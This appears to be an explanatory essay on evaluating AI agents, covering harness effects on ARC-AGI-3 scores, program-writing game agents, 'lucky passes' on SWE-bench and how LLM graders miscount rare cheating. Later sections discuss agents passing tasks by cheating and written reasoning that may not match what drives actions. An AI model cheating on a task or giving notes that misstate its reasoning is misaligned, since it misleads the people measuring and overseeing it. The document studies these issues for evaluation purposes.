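A language model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories.

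At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter. Its best result, 99.9%, came from the adapter at a slightly lower effort. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the adapter, so the agent's memory mattered far more than how long it thought about each move. The adapter runs also cost less.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard-harness results for three newer models. The right-hand column has the scores from ARC Prize's results page, which evidently come from the adapter:

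| Model | Standard harness | Listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

Fable 5.2 leads by more than ten points in the standard harness but is third in the right-hand column, where only 2.5 points separate the four models.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also repeated, to results from different harnesses: 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much GPT-5.6 Sol's scores improved when it kept its reasoning and compressed its history. With these changes, it solved all six levels of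 a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official harness.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. Human players remember why they made their last move, and wiping their memory after every turn would be a strange way to test their ability. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same interface. It is also easier to check, since everything the model carries forward is in notes that people can read. ARC Prize now reports both results.

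A harness can also contain a lot of human problem-solving. The foundation hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% without a harness to 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. As with the game variations in Atari, a strategy that looks general on the games its designers knew can be useless on the next one, so the private games are designed to differ from the public ones.

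The number of attempts behind a score also matters. The human players had one attempt per game, but Lehmann and colleagues point out that one reported result of 98.98% came from using another model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and keeping the better run. Another system, PRO-LONG, rose from 94.6% to 97.4% after its developers reran some games and kept the better results.

### Agents that write a program of the game

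Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, present a harness that gets a language model to treat each game like a small scientific problem:

1. The agent writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and the chosen action.
2. The harness runs the program on every move made so far and reports each wrong prediction, so that the agent can correct the program.
3. The agent searches inside the program for a series of moves that reaches a goal. The goal can be to finish the level or to set up an experiment.
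4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict.

Only the moves in the last step count as actions. An agent can try thousands of moves inside its program for free.

With Claude Fable 5 on the public games, Schema scored 99.2%, compared with 58.7% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding software. It finished every game in fewer actions than the human baseline and took 57% of the baseline's actions overall. To find out which parts of the harness mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the highest human action counts:

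| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checking the program against past moves | 62.3% |
| Without the search for plans | 59.2% |
| With written notes instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping at wrong predictions | 52.4% |

The action logs show where the losses came from. In one level, the agent had to transform a symbol to match a target before its energy ran out. The agent without the search tools had written a program that correctly predicted all 252 earlier moves, but it worked out the route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete version. In another level, the agent without the stopping rule assumed it could reuse refueling stations. It kept going for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

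Tycho's results show that a more accurate program doesn't always lead to better play. Lehmann and colleagues compared four ways of organizing the work, all with Claude Opus 4.8. In one, a second agent repaired the program automatically whenever it made a wrong prediction. In another, the playing agent decided when to ask for help. Just before each move, the programs in the automatic version predicted 88.1% of the tested screen changes correctly, compared with 16.2% in the on-request version. But the automatic version scored 83.07%, while the on-request version scored 88.49%. An agent with no program scored 79.07%.

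Each version played each game only once, and the on-request version's advantage over the automatic one could easily disappear with a different selection of games. Its advantage over having no program is more reliable. An agent can do well with a program that is usually wrong about the next screen, perhaps because it needs only a few facts about the game to choose a good move. A program can also predict every movement on the screen but be wrong about the goal.

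This way of playing is alien in the sense used for Move 37. People probably also imagine moves before making them, but they don't keep exact track of thousands at a time, and the participants in ARC-AGI-3's human tests had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. The agent completes the levels under the same rules as everyone else, so the strategy isn't degenerate. Writing the program is arguably the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, since its designers list modeling the environment as one of the four things they wanted to test.

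The action count leaves out most of the agent's effort. The Opus 5 run with Tycho called the language model about 15,100 times, at an estimated cost of $119 per game. ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $13 per attempted game, before bonuses, and half of their attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. It is fair to say that these agents need less experience with a new game than people do, but they learn more efficiently than people only if their thinking isn't counted.

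### Passing tests by a poor route

Outside games, task results are often just pass or fail. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, an agent succeeds if its final code change passes the tests. It can do this by finding the cause of the problem and fixing it, or by trying edits until one works.

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, measured how often the second kind of success happens. They collected 2,614 runs of one coding agent, OpenHands, on 60 of these problems, using eight language models. For each of the 47 problems with at least five passing runs, they merged those runs into a map of known solutions that branches where the runs took different steps. Software then labeled every step of a run as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping, and compared the run with a map built from other passing runs.

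Each run got a quality score out of 100. Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 (20.2%) scored at least 70 and were labeled "ideal", and 785 (69.1%) were labeled "solid". The remaining 122 (10.7%) scored below 47 and were labeled "lucky passes". In these runs, the agents, for example, repeated edits that had already failed, broke working code, or never checked their solution.

The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. When Sahoo and colleagues ranked the eight models by quality instead of pass rate, some moved by up to five places. Two agents with similar pass rates can therefore work very differently, as can two Atari policies with the same score.

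The labels for individual steps seem reliable, since seven annotators agreed on 96% of a sample of 200. It is less certain that the low-scoring runs were lucky. The cutoff of 47 comes from an earlier set of 278 runs, where a similar value best separated passes from failures on a related score, so a "lucky" pass is roughly one that looks like a failure. Also, 35 of the 100 points depend on taking the same steps as other successful runs, so an entirely new solution, however good, could score at most 65 and would never count as ideal. Anyone using this method should read the low-scoring runs before dismissing them, because a good new strategy can look like a mistake at first, as Move 37 did to Go players.

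Giving the model the same problem again would test for luck more directly. If its passing runs were mostly luck, it should fail more of the repeats than a model whose passing runs were orderly.

A lucky pass isn't a score exploit. If the tests are good, the software works afterwards, and the run is fair evidence that the agent can fix such problems. It is weaker evidence that the agent will keep succeeding in a larger project, where each test takes hours or a bad edit is hard to undo.

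### When cheating counts as success

Agents can also pass tasks by cheating, which is the closest equivalent to an Atari score exploit. Cheating can add at most 1 percentage point to an agent's success rate if the agent cheats in 1% of its runs, but up to 50 points if it cheats in half of them. An agent may cheat much more on some tasks than on others, so each benchmark has to measure how often agents cheat on its tasks.

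A comparison with people can depend on how the benchmark counts runs in which the agent cheats. Suppose people complete 60 of 100 tasks, and an agent passes 70 but cheats on 20 of those. The agent scores 117% of human performance if the 20 count as successes and 83% if they count as failures. Counting them as failures may underestimate what the agent can do, because it might have solved some of them without cheating. Rerunning those tasks with the loophole closed would show how many it can solve. Until then, it makes sense to publish both scores.

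### What readable logs make easier

To find out where points come from in an Atari game, researchers usually log joystick moves and guess at the reasons for them. Language-model agents leave much more to read, including notes and code. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-6 Astra kept notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which record the player's position and whether it is carrying anything. In a maze game with guards, where it had a code interpreter, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

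A model's recorded reasoning can reveal problems that its score does not. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* replayed each action next to the model's reasoning and found three common mistakes. The models understood what a single action did but drew the wrong general rule from it, they mistook the game for a different one they knew, or they completed a level without learning how the game worked. In the last case, the model gets full credit for completing the level, and the misunderstanding shows up only in its reasoning or on the next level.

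Readable reasoning can also show that training data helped a model's score. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, though the prompt hadn't mentioned the benchmark or its color code. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, so its score partly reflected familiarity with the format. Finding an equivalent cue in an Atari agent's network would take much more work.

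### What stays hard

The reasons an agent writes down may not be the ones that determine its actions. For example, in Tycho's run with Opus 5, the program-writing agent made only 129 recommendations over 6,641 actions, and the playing agent followed 109 of them exactly. The programs may have influenced many other moves indirectly, but nobody could tell by reading the programs alone. With ARC Prize's adapter, testers also can't see the reasoning that the model carries from move to move.

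As in Pong, changing the game is a better test than reading an explanation. Suppose an agent writes in its notes that blue switches open doors, but the blue switch has been on the left in every level so far. The agent may have learned to use the blue switch or the left one. If researchers move the blue switch to the right and the agent still goes left, its notes did not describe what it was doing. ARC-AGI-3's games run on an engine written in Python, so its designers could make such changes far more easily than researchers can edit the memory of an Atari console.

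Checking the logs is also a lot of work, and many evaluators leave it to another language model. Such graders make mistakes. In the Gran Turismo experiments, GPT-4.1 agreed with human judges less often than they agreed with one another. Errors matter most when the behavior is rare. If an agent cheats in a share $p$ of its runs, and the grader flags a share $t$ of the cheating runs and a share $f$ of the honest ones, the reported cheating rate is

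$$r = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

Suppose a grader catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. If an agent cheats in 1% of its runs, the reported rate is 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the flagged runs are honest. For an agent that cheats in half of its runs, the reported rate is 46%, which is nearly right. A gap of one or two points between two well-behaved models could therefore come entirely from the grader. People should review random samples of both flagged and unflagged runs to estimate the grader's detection rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$.

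Ordinary software can get the result wrong as well. Lehmann and colleagues found that the evaluation code for AERA, another agent for ARC-AGI-3, handled a win, a game over and a missing response the same way. The agent then recorded all three as solved.
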